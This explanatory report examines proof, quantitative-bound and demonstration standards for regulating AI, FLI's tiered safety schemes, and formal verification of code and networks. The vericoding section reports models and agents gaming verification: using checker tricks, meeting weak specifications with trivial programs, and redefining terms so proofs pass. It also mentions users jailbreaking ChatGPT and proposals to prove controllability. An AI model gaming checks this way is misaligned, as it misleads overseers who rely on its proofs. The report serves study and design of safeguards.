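# Provable, quantitatively bounded and demonstrated safety as standards for regulating AI

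## What can it mean to require that an AI system be proved safe?

Makers of drugs, reactors and aircraft generally have to satisfy a public authority that their products are safe before they may sell or run them. Many people who want artificial intelligence (AI) regulated propose the same arrangement for the most capable AI systems, often by saying that developers should have to prove their systems safe. This can mean at least three things. A developer might have to supply a mathematical proof that the system has some stated property, an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe, or evidence and argument good enough to persuade a competent judge. Each standard requires different work from the developer and leaves the public exposed to different risks.

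One prominent source of the demand is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. It lobbies in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere, funds research and runs public campaigns. Its *Our people* page lists Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as founder and chair. In *UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), a page published before the first government summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, FLI called for binding law under which companies "must prove the safety of their experiments before they develop advanced AI systems".

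The Future of Life Institute's wording matters partly because it reaches many people. Its 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the largest models drew 33,707 signatures, according to FLI's *Make AI Safe* page. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI lists among its projects, include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) reported Aguirre's warning that unchecked AI development could end with machines running civilisation. FLI has also proposed legislation, the *AI Threat Prevention Act* (published 4 December 2026), which would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems and would ban the most dangerous ones.

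The other reason is that Tegmark, FLI's chair, helped to write the technical literature. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control very powerful AI. Tegmark also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which set out a research programme for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The summit demand does not include Tegmark's 2023 distinction between a weak and a strong sense of "provable", or FLI's proposal for different kinds of assurance at different tiers of risk.

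### Two senses of "prove", and a number that is neither

In mathematics, to prove a statement is to derive it from premises by steps that fixed rules allow. If the premises are true and every step is sound, the conclusion must be true. Computer scientists apply this idea to machines through formal verification. They write a specification, a precise statement in logic or code of what a system must or must not do, and then use a computer to check a proof that the system meets it. Tegmark and Omohundro define a "provably compliant system" this way. Much of their case depends on the fact that cheap, simple hardware can check a proof even if it was very hard to find, and that even a machine far cleverer than its makers cannot prove a falsehood.

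Engineers have nonetheless disagreed about what counts as a proof. In the 1980s a British defence laboratory at Malvern designed VIPER, a microprocessor for uses such as aircraft and reactor control. It was the first commercially available microprocessor to carry a claim of proven correctness. MacKenzie (1991) wrote in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the dispute over that claim exposed a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". VIPER's specification had several levels, from the logic gates up to the instructions that a programmer uses. Machine-assisted proofs connected some of the levels, but nobody ever completed the verification, though a buyer could easily have taken "proven correct" to mean that someone had.

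Courts use the word "proof" differently. The philosopher Lewis Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), describes a standard of proof as a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough for a positive judgement, such as a guilty verdict. Criminal courts in many countries convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Civil courts usually require proof on the balance of probabilities, which lawyers commonly read as "more likely than not". By Ross's account, the criminal formula grew out of a worry in the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries that almost nothing could be proved with absolute certainty. Proof of everyday matters therefore came to depend on the conscience of the person who weighed the evidence. A legal proof can thus meet every requirement and still have a false conclusion, as when several honest witnesses make the same mistake and a careful jury convicts an innocent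 person.

Tegmark and Omohundro use both senses of "prove" within a few lines. A biotech company, they write, has to prove to experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug meets certain safety standards. Those experts read the results of clinical trials and form a judgement. An AI developer would have to prove its system safe "analogously", except that enforcement would be fully automatic. Powerful hardware would not run any code that lacked a machine-checkable proof. The analogy holds for the duty on the company but not for the evidence, because drug companies do not submit mathematical proofs of how their products will affect patients.

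A probability differs from both mathematical and legal proof. The claim that a disaster has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year may follow strictly from a mathematical model, or it may be somebody's guess. A high probability isn't automatically proof in court either. Ross retells a standard puzzle in which a bus injures a pedestrian, and the only evidence about its owner is that the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that route. On the balance of probabilities the company should lose, yet many people are reluctant to hold it liable. They are also reluctant to convict a prisoner solely because ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard, where he was one of the hundred, attacked a guard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), only a minority of legal scholars think probability theory can model legal proof. The puzzle may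 be weaker than it first seems, however. Ross adds tyre marks and a lost hubcap to the bus case, both of which are still statistical evidence, and finds the reluctance to blame the company much harder to defend.

A precise figure can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the trial of Sally Clark, a British woman whose two infant sons had died. A paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,543, and squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two. That calculation is valid only if the deaths were independent, but genes or surroundings may predispose a family to such deaths. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction. A regulator given a very small probability by an AI developer is in a similar position to that jury, and also needs the reasoning behind the number.

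### Three standards and one example

Suppose a company wants an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, to control the switches in a regional electricity network. The agent reads voltages and currents across the region and sends commands that open or close switches to reroute power or cut it off.

*Provable safety*, or the proof standard, requires a machine-checkable mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, satisfies a stated specification. For the electricity agent, engineers might draw up a list A of approved commands. The company would then have to prove that, for every possible set of readings x, the command c(x) that the agent sends is in A. A single exception among billions of possible readings would make the theorem false. The proof is about a mathematical model of the agent, so it holds for the installed machine only as far as the model is accurate.

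*Quantitatively bounded safety*, or the bound standard, requires a justified claim that the probability of a defined harm, over a defined period or number of uses, is below a set number. Here the company would have to show that the agent's chance of causing a regional blackout is below 1 in 10,000 a year. It would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts, including how the network responds to each command, how demand varies and how often equipment fails. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on risk management for advanced AI, reports a similar limit in US nuclear regulation, where reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 years. Disasters can still happen under such a limit. If the risk were exactly at the limit, a network would have about a 0.3% chance of at least one blackout over thirty years.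 Among a hundred such networks, if their failures were independent, the chance of at least one blackout in a given year would be about 1%.

*Demonstrated safety*, or the demonstration standard, requires convincing a judge, through tests, records and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company might try the agent on a simulated network, then run it for some months beside human operators who could overrule it. It would submit the results with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in that setting. The regulator would then decide whether the trials and the argument were good enough. Besides evidence of how a model behaves, *Affirmative safety* includes evidence about its internal workings and training, and about the developer's information security, safety culture and emergency plans.

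These requirements differ in subject as well as in rigour. The theorem is about commands, the number is about blackouts, and the regulator's decision is about fitness for a particular job. Dalrymple and colleagues treat a formal proof and a sound upper bound on probability as two forms of "quantitative" safety guarantee, since in their scheme a verifier produces either one from a world model and a specification. That grouping is reasonable for a research programme, but a regulator has more reason to keep them apart, because a theorem like the electricity one allows no exceptions within the model, while a bound allows failures up to a stated rate.

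### What a standard has to settle

A legislature that adopts any of the three standards still has to specify the harm or property the rule covers, the form of the evidence, the pass mark and the degree of confidence required. It also has to decide who bears the burden of proof, who judges, and whether the rule applies before training, internal use or release.

Defining the harm is hard because a risk figure means little without its unit. As *Affirmative safety* explains, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 0.1% goal for deaths from reactor accidents means 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already run, not a 0.1% probability of death. The paper's illustrative limits for AI include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It gives no period for these limits, though a chance per year would impose a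 different duty from a chance per model or per company. A risk threshold combines a probability like these with a severity, and forbids activities above that level of risk. A severity threshold is simpler because it sets the size of harm, such as a number of deaths, at which a rule applies, and leaves open how unlikely that harm must be.

The form of the evidence determines which failures can go undetected. Testers may miss an important failure, and Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that experimental tests alone cannot support a strong guarantee. They cite the example of ChatGPT. It went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. This is good evidence against relying on tests for a general chatbot that millions of strangers will try to trick. It is less relevant to the electricity agent, because engineers can list its possible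 commands in advance.

People easily confuse the pass mark with the degree of confidence that a system meets it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a failure, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The pass mark there is one in a million, and "probably" is the confidence. That confidence is not very high, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence would need roughly three million failure-free miles. The pass mark itself is a matter of choice. On the International Electrotechnical Commission's scale, as *Affirmative safety* reports it, a failure with a yearly chance just under 1 in 10,000 counts as "occasional", and it counts as "incredible"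 only below 1 in 10 million. Some frameworks, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, do not specify an acceptable level of risk.

The burden of proof determines which side must produce the evidence and loses if it is inadequate. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so a court that remains in doubt acquits. An AI system that nobody understands can therefore go on sale if the regulator must show that it is dangerous, but not if the developer must show that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden on developers above some threshold of risk or capability, and *Affirmative safety* observes that industries with mature risk management already do so. How strong the evidence must be is a separate question, since a developer could bear the burden and still face a very low standard of proof. Ross explains standards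 of proof as a balance between two errors, convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. For AI the corresponding errors are keeping a safe system from people it would help and allowing a dangerous one, and supporters of strict rules hold that the second can be incomparably worse.

The standard partly determines who can judge the evidence. A small program can check a formal proof, although people still have to decide whether the specification is right. A probability estimate needs reviewers who can question the world model. A safety case needs a regulator, or another independent body, with enough expertise and access to disagree with the company. The available evidence also depends on when the requirement applies. FLI's 2023 demand applied before companies develop advanced systems, when a developer has no finished model to test and can offer only its plans, its precautions and results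 from earlier models. FLI's 2026 proposal applies before use or deployment, when testers can examine the system itself but the developer has already taken the risks of training it.

| Standard | What the developer submits | What counts as a pass | Who or what judges | Electricity agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable safety | A specification, a model of the system and a machine-checkable proof | The proof is valid for every case in the model | A proof checker, with people to approve the specification and model | It never sends a command outside the approved list |
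| Quantitatively bounded safety | A probability estimate with its data, world model and assumptions | The probability is below the set number, at the required confidence | A regulator able to review the estimate | Its chance of causing a regional blackout is below 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Demonstrated safety | Tests, records and a safety case | The judge finds the system safe enough for the stated use | A regulator or independent body | Trials and argument satisfy the regulator |

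## How did FLI assign the three standards to different AI systems?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has twice sorted AI systems into tiers and set a different safety standard for each tier. It published the first scheme in *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), two days before the Bletchley Park summit, and a revised scheme in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025). In both schemes, the weakest systems need no approval, the next tier needs a government audit, and the tier above that needs a quantitative bound on risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work at an expert's level, needs a proof of safety. The 2025 version changed which systems belong in each tier and who must approve them.

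### The 2023 levels

FLI took the idea of four "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a voluntary commitment that, in FLI's reading, let development continue for as long as companies considered it safe. FLI instead wanted binding law and an immediate pause on every system that did not yet meet the requirements. A system can reach any level through its capabilities alone. At the upper two levels, the amount of computation used to train it can also be enough on its own. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

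| Level | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Negligible potential for harm, as with a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, such as bioweapon instructions too unreliable to be useful | Registration with the national authority | Safety audits by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy, or "very capable" status under the EU's AI Act | National authority approves a safety plan | "Quantitative safety bounds": national authorities approve the laboratory's assessment that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels |
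| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ FLOP, or the potential to enable AGI | International agency approves a safety plan | "Provable safety": the agency certifies the laboratory's formal verification that the model meets required specifications |

ASL-2 uses the demonstration standard, with the government doing the testing. The audits cover security against theft of the model and include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, both from outside and with access to its internal workings. At ASL-3 the laboratory must provide the evidence itself, by analysing the probabilities of various harms. FLI modelled this requirement on the regulation of aircraft, reactors and medicines, and added that the probabilities must allow for deliberate attacks. These are harder to account for than a mechanical fault such as a valve wearing out, whose frequency an engineer can estimate, because attackers search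 for the inputs on which a chatbot fails.

FLI said that the specifications for ASL-4 systems must include cybersecurity, controllability, a kill-switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values, and robustness to malicious use. A new international agency, perhaps similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify the systems. Until governments had created it, each ASL-4 system would need the UN Security Council's approval, so any of the council's five permanent members could have vetoed an American company's model.

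The developer bears the burden of proof at every level that needs approval, but the form of the evidence varies by level. FLI described its approvals as broadly modelled on the FDA's, in that laboratories would have to satisfy government-appointed experts. Developers of anything above ASL-1 would also be liable for harm their models contributed to, even if the harm came from a stolen copy.

### Seventeen proposals and no column for proof

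FLI published the policy with a scorecard of 17 proposals for governing AI, including its own. It gave each proposal a tick or a cross in twelve columns. One column shows whether a proposal puts the burden on the developer "to demonstrate safety", which FLI defined as a duty to provide evidence or justification before training and deployment. Another shows whether it contains "quantitative risk bounds", which FLI defined as numerical limits on the risks or harm a system might pose.

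FLI gave seven of the 17 proposals a tick for putting the burden of proof on developers and four a tick for quantitative bounds. Three got both: the Ditchley Declaration, FLI's own policy, and an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that called for shutting advanced AI development down. Two versions of the EU's AI Act then under negotiation put the burden on developers without setting a number, as did the proposal of the campaign group PauseAI and a draft treaty on AI safety. An open letter in favour of an AI treaty set a number but did not put the burden on developers. The other nine, including Anthropic's policy and President Biden's executive order on AI, did neither.

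The scorecard has no column for formal proof, so FLI's policy got no tick for its strictest requirement, a mathematical proof at ASL-4. A legislator comparing the 17 rows could not have learned that FLI wanted such a proof, or whether anyone else did. Some of the ticks are also generous. FLI credited itself with quantitative bounds, although its policy only requires authorities to set a risk figure and doesn't give one. Yudkowsky's essay has ticks in all twelve columns, though it calls for a shutdown, which would leave little use for a risk estimate. FLI may have been scoring how strict each proposal was as much as the kind of evidence it required.

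### The 2025 tiers

Fifteen months later FLI replaced the four levels with five Risk Tiers, RT0 to RT4. A regulator would no longer ask how much harm a system could do. It would count how many of three properties the system has to a high degree:

- Strong autonomy means carrying out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, as self-driving cars and trading bots do.
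- Strong generality means a wide scope of application, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained the model, and a real ability to learn new ones.
- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the model does best and, if the model is general, across a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
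| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | "Qualitative guarantees": safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | "Quantitative guarantees": national authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels |
| RT3 | Strong in all three, which FLI equates with AGI | National authority approves a safety and security plan | "Formal guarantees": national authorities certify the company's formal verification that the system meets required specifications |
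| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Ban, until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

FLI placed AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, in RT1 because it is better than any human at its one task but neither autonomous nor general. It also placed OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 in RT1, because GPT-3 was general but not very competent. FLI placed OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that was new at the time, in RT2 because it was both general and strong in intelligence.

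Counting how many of the three properties a system has is simple, but it tracks danger less closely than the 2023 triggers did. FLI lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in RT2 beside o3, so DeepMind would have to give the authorities a risk assessment. The 2023 policy would presumably have left it at ASL-1 with the chess programs. FLI counts self-driving cars as autonomous but not general, so a car that drives as well as an expert falls in RT2 and faces a stricter standard than one that drives worse, which falls in RT1.

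Counting strong properties can also make the requirements too lenient. Suppose a biology model matches experts at designing dangerous viruses but cannot act autonomously or do other tasks. Because it is strong in only one property, it would need only an audit. Under the 2023 policy, the same model would have reached ASL-3 for raising the risk of catastrophic misuse, and its developer would have had to put a numerical bound on that risk.

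FLI also removed "alignment with human values" from the list of things to verify formally, but kept cybersecurity, controllability, the kill-switch and robustness to malicious use. It gave no reason, though human values are much harder to specify precisely than a working off-switch. The text beside the table focuses on control and requires a mathematical proof that a Tier 3 system is controllable, including a proof that it will never resist being turned off.

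Certification moved from the international agency to the national authorities of every country where people can use the system. The Security Council no longer has a role, and international agreement now matters only for lifting the cap at RT4. These changes would remove the single veto, but a company might face dozens of separate reviews, and two countries could disagree about whether the same proof covered the right specifications.

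The 2025 revision loosened one requirement and tightened another. In 2023, a developer whose system needed a quantitative bound on its risk also needed an approved safety plan before training, whereas at RT2 it now only has to register. The 2023 policy required a proof of safety for models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, so a company with a flawless proof could have deployed one, but the revision banned them.

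FLI's president, Aguirre, published a variant under his own name in the online *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, a 2023 essay that he rewrote and greatly expanded in March 2025. The *Appendixes* use nearly the same triggers as FLI's table but ask for different evidence. At the third tier, the developer submits a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels and that the system meets the required specifications, which again include alignment with human values. Aguirre's table does not mention formal verification. His tiers also build on one another, so a system at the second tier needs independent audits as well as a bound on risk. FLI's own table does not make clear whether a company with a formal proof would still need an audit or a quantitative bound on risk.

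### What FLI left for regulators to decide

Neither FLI scheme sets an authorised level of risk, defines "major harm", or specifies whether the limit applies per year or per model and how confident the authority must be that a system is below it. A regulator could authorise a 1 in 100 chance of major harm each year, or 1 in 10 million, and follow FLI's text equally well. FLI prescribes no method either, though in 2025 it referred readers to Dalrymple and colleagues for approaches it considered promising. At the top tier, FLI specifies who certifies the proof but not who writes the specifications or which world model they must hold in. It also provides no test for whether a system is "strong" in one of the three properties.

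FLI acknowledged that its 2023 framework would need more specification, and legislatures often leave specific figures to an expert agency. But until someone sets those figures, nobody can tell whether the quantitative tier is strict or lax.

FLI compared the scale of these risks with limits in other industries. In 2025 it wrote that US nuclear plants may operate only if experts approve a study putting the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) policy paper gives the goal for core damage, the nearest measure to a meltdown, as the 1 in 10,000 a year already mentioned, which is a hundred times looser. It adds that the safety goals are not for specific licensing decisions. Another NRC paper (1998) gives one in a million as a guideline, proposed for further study, for a large release of radioactive material. Regulators judged the early reactors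 without any such number because no method for calculating one existed until 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

### Which standard would a model of late 2026 face?

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the start of December 2026, would probably fall in RT3. FLI already counted GPT-4 as strongly general, so Claude Fable 5.2 would count too. On autonomy, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures how well models complete long tasks, that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours. That is near the upper end of what METR's tests could measure. A model with that ability can carry out many-step tasks without much supervision.

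Fable 5.2's intelligence is more debatable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A regulator could conclude that Fable 5.2 does not yet match experts across a broad range of tasks. The model would then be in RT2, and Anthropic would have to provide a quantitative bound on its risk instead of a proof that it is safe.

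However, FLI set a lower bar than Epoch's when it called o3 strong in intelligence. On an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks, o3 scores 149 and Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心). The test conditions differed somewhat between the two companies' models, but the gap is large. A regulator who followed FLI's example would have to count Fable 5.2 as strong in all three properties and require formal verification before anyone used it. Fable 5.2 is a neural network, and FLI's 2025 text describes neural networks as unverifiable black boxes. FLI hopes that AI will write verifiable code to replace them.

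The compute cap could still move a model from RT3 into RT4, where a proof would not help. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or half the cap. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Those models would also have been below the compute trigger for ASL-3, so under the 2023 policy only their abilities would have placed them in that level. FLI had foreseen something like this in 2023, when it wrote that the international agency could lower the triggers as algorithms improved.

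"Most" allows for exceptions, and outsiders can only guess how much compute was used to train the largest models. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) labelled a training run of 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP, which is above the cap, as "probably Mythos 5". After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov used a much lower figure, 3×10²⁶ FLOP for the related Fable 5.0, in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread.

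The answer also depends on how a regulator counts computation. FLI's 2025 table has no rule for this, so it is unclear whether the limit on computation in use applies to one running copy of a model or to all the copies a company runs at once. Aguirre's appendixes do have a rule for training, under which the total for a small model trained on a larger model's output includes the computation that went into both. A model could therefore be well under the cap by its developer's count but over it by Aguirre's.

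## What would a mathematical proof of safety require, and what would it leave unproved?

FLI's highest permitted tier requires formal verification, but FLI did not describe what a company would have to file. In ordinary verification practice, the file would contain a specification, a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and a proof that the modelled system meets the specification. A small program would then check the proof. Ideally, the regulator would supply this program. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker. Checking the proof confirms that the conclusion follows from the model. It does not establish whether the specification describes what people need, or whether the model matches the real system and its surroundings.

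### A proof for the electricity agent

For the electricity agent, with x for its readings, c(x) for its command and A for the approved list, the specification fits on one line:

For every x, c(x) ∈ A.

The symbol ∈ means "is in". If the agent is a large neural network, nobody may be able to prove this directly. Engineers can get around the problem by putting a simple filter, F, between the agent and the switches. The filter passes on any approved command and replaces every other command with a default, h, which means "leave all switches as they are" and is itself on the list:

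F(u) = u if u ∈ A, and F(u) = h if u ∉ A.

The switches now receive F(c(x)), so the engineers have to prove that F(c(x)) ∈ A for all readings x. If c(x) is on the list of approved commands, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends h, which is also on the list. The switches therefore receive an approved command whatever the readings are, which proves the theorem.

This proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its commands, so it holds for an agent of any size, even one that an attacker has taken over. It assumes a model of the installation in which every command passes through the filter, nobody can edit the list, and the chip runs the filter as written. An inspector has to check these assumptions by other means, because they concern the actual cables, passwords and chip.

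An approved command can still cause a blackout. Suppose a town is using 120 megawatts, split equally between two lines that can each carry 100. "Open line 1" is on the list because repair crews need to work on a dead line. If the agent sends that command now, all 120 megawatts shift to line 2, the safety equipment disconnects the overloaded line, and the town loses power, even though the theorem is still true. The default command can also cause harm, since leaving every switch alone can be the wrong response to an overheating line.

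The engineers could write a stronger specification, about consequences. Let G be the set of network states in which every district has power and no line is overloaded. Let T(s, u, d) be the state that follows when the network is in state s, the filter lets through command u, and demand is d. The new property is:

For every s ∈ G and every d in the expected range, T(s, u, d) ∈ G.

If the network starts in G, this property keeps it there after any number of commands. In the two-line town, the engineers might largely achieve this with a filter that lets a line open only when demand is below 100 megawatts. But T is a world model, and it can be wrong in many ways. A line may carry less than 100 megawatts on a hot day, demand may rise while line 1 is open, a meter may be faulty, or a tree may fall on line 2. The theorem about commands needed no assumptions about these conditions because it did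 not cover the town's supply.

Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, that is only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If each extra symbol doubles that number, there are about a trillion candidates for a proof of 40 symbols. Splitting the goal into two independent halves, each with a proof of 20 symbols, reduces the search to about two million candidates in total. Programmers already divide large programs into small parts in a similar way, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do the same with proofs.

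### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan

The 2023 proposal extends this arrangement from one filter to much of the world's dangerous equipment. Its basic unit is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Early uses proved simple properties, such as that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can now find proofs of much more complicated properties.

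They would also build *provably compliant hardware*, devices that act only when a *provable contract* allows it. Such a contract is a formal rule that secure hardware checks before each action. The processors in a data centre would run only code with a valid proof, a DNA synthesiser would print only sequences with a proof of safety, and a drone would need a proof to take off. *Provable meta-contracts* would control changes to the contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure. In the paper's main example, terrorists try to use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone, but the hardware blocks them at each stage because they lack the required proof.

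Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They call this part of the plan controversial. Networks would still do the learning, since their great advantage is that training can improve them in small steps. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. A language model might write that software directly, or a second AI might extract the algorithm from the trained network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers.

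Tegmark described a small success in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool turned a network that had learned to add into Python code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Addition is a favourable case because it has a short, exact definition, and most of what a chatbot knows does not. Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that a system may need to be as capable as AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code. In that case, the method would become available only after somebody had built the kind of system it was meant to make safe.

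Other parts of the plan need much less. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest chips that stop unless they receive a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, an idea they first heard from Aguirre. A regulator could shut down every system that depended on the tokens by no longer issuing them. "No valid token, no computation" is a short specification, and engineers could try to prove that a chip meets it without understanding the AI that runs on the chip.

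### Can AI write the code and the proofs?

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the really hard steps were writing code to a specification and proving that it complies. Two years later, Tegmark and twelve co-authors measured progress on both in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025). "Vericoding" is their name for having a language model write a program from a formal specification and prove that it complies. They assembled 12,504 formal specifications and gave a large share of them to nine models.

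Each model received a file with gaps where the code and proof should go. A script searched its answer for known tricks, such as a Lean command that makes the checker accept an unfinished proof, and then the proof checker examined the file. If either found a fault, the model received the error messages and could try again, usually with a limit of five attempts in total. The tasks came in three languages: Dafny, which uses an automatic solver for much of the proving; Verus, which does the same for Rust programs; and Lean, in which the user normally builds the proof step by step.

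| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus/Rust | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The paper's headline rates are in the middle column, so a developer with one model should expect the lower figures. Most of the tasks had solutions under 100 lines long. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean came last because models had trained on it mainly for mathematics, and because five attempts gave them few chances to see how a proof was going.

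The paper also reports that success on an easier test, DafnyBench, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. In this test, the model is given an existing Dafny program and supplies the annotations that the solver needs to verify it. The 68% was the score of the best single model in June 2024, while the 96% again combines several models. Claude Opus 4.1 alone reached 89%, so the gain between single models was 21 percentage points.

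Bursuc and colleagues' manual checks may be their most useful result for regulation. They inspected a random sample of successful answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. When a specification was weak, the models sometimes met it with a trivial program. The proofs were valid, but about a quarter of the sample proved something other than what was intended. These were mostly programs that fit on a page or two.

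Results since then depend heavily on the set-up. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 24.6%, and the American closed models had gained at most four percentage points on their predecessors. Agents that can work for longer do far better. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gave agents 100 proof tasks from real software projects, including compilers and circuit libraries. Two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, solved 93 to 100 of them without special tools. The model that solved 93 in Codex solved only 67 in OpenCode, another agent program.

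Lwin also had an agent attempt PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a notoriously hard university mathematics contest. It solved all of them, at an average cost of $4.72. The best result Bursuc and colleagues could cite in August 2025 was just over 50%. Cost and difficulty are therefore much weaker objections to the proof standard than they were in 2023, at least when someone has already specified exactly what to prove.

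A valid proof can still mislead if an agent changes the definitions behind it. For example, an agent could redefine the "greatest" element of a set, normally a member that no other member exceeds, to mean any member. It could then "prove" that 3 is the greatest element of the set containing 3 and 5 without changing the theorem's wording. Lwin therefore compares the statement with the original, and a fresh reviewer who cannot see the first agent's work examines each proof. Lwin also checked which assumptions the proofs relied on. When unapproved assumptions were excluded, the unaided scores fell from 93–100 to 82–89, partly because the projects themselves contained unproved results.

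AI has meanwhile moved from contest problems to research. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard model of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Mathematicians had stated the problem precisely long before, so the AI only had to find the proof. Because no real fluid moves infinitely fast, the theorem is true of the equations but identifies a case in which they stop describing water. A company with the same AI could prove far more about its product than it could a year earlier, but it would still have to choose the specification and justify the mathematical model.

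### How large a neural network can anyone verify?

If Tegmark and Omohundro are right, developers will eventually replace networks with code. Until then, a regulator who wants a proof about a current model has to rely on tools that analyse networks directly. Most of the best tools take a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. If all of that output range is acceptable, the property holds. If the range is too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

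Researchers compare these tools every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Network | Parameters | Property to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small simulated aircraft | 275 | The controlled system is stable within a given region |
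| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | 13,000 | Its turning advice meets set conditions for given ranges of five inputs |
| Two image-recognition transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays right when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Predictor of settings for a power network | 4,000–680,000 | The settings break limits on power flow, generation and voltage by no more than a tolerance |
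| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays right when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

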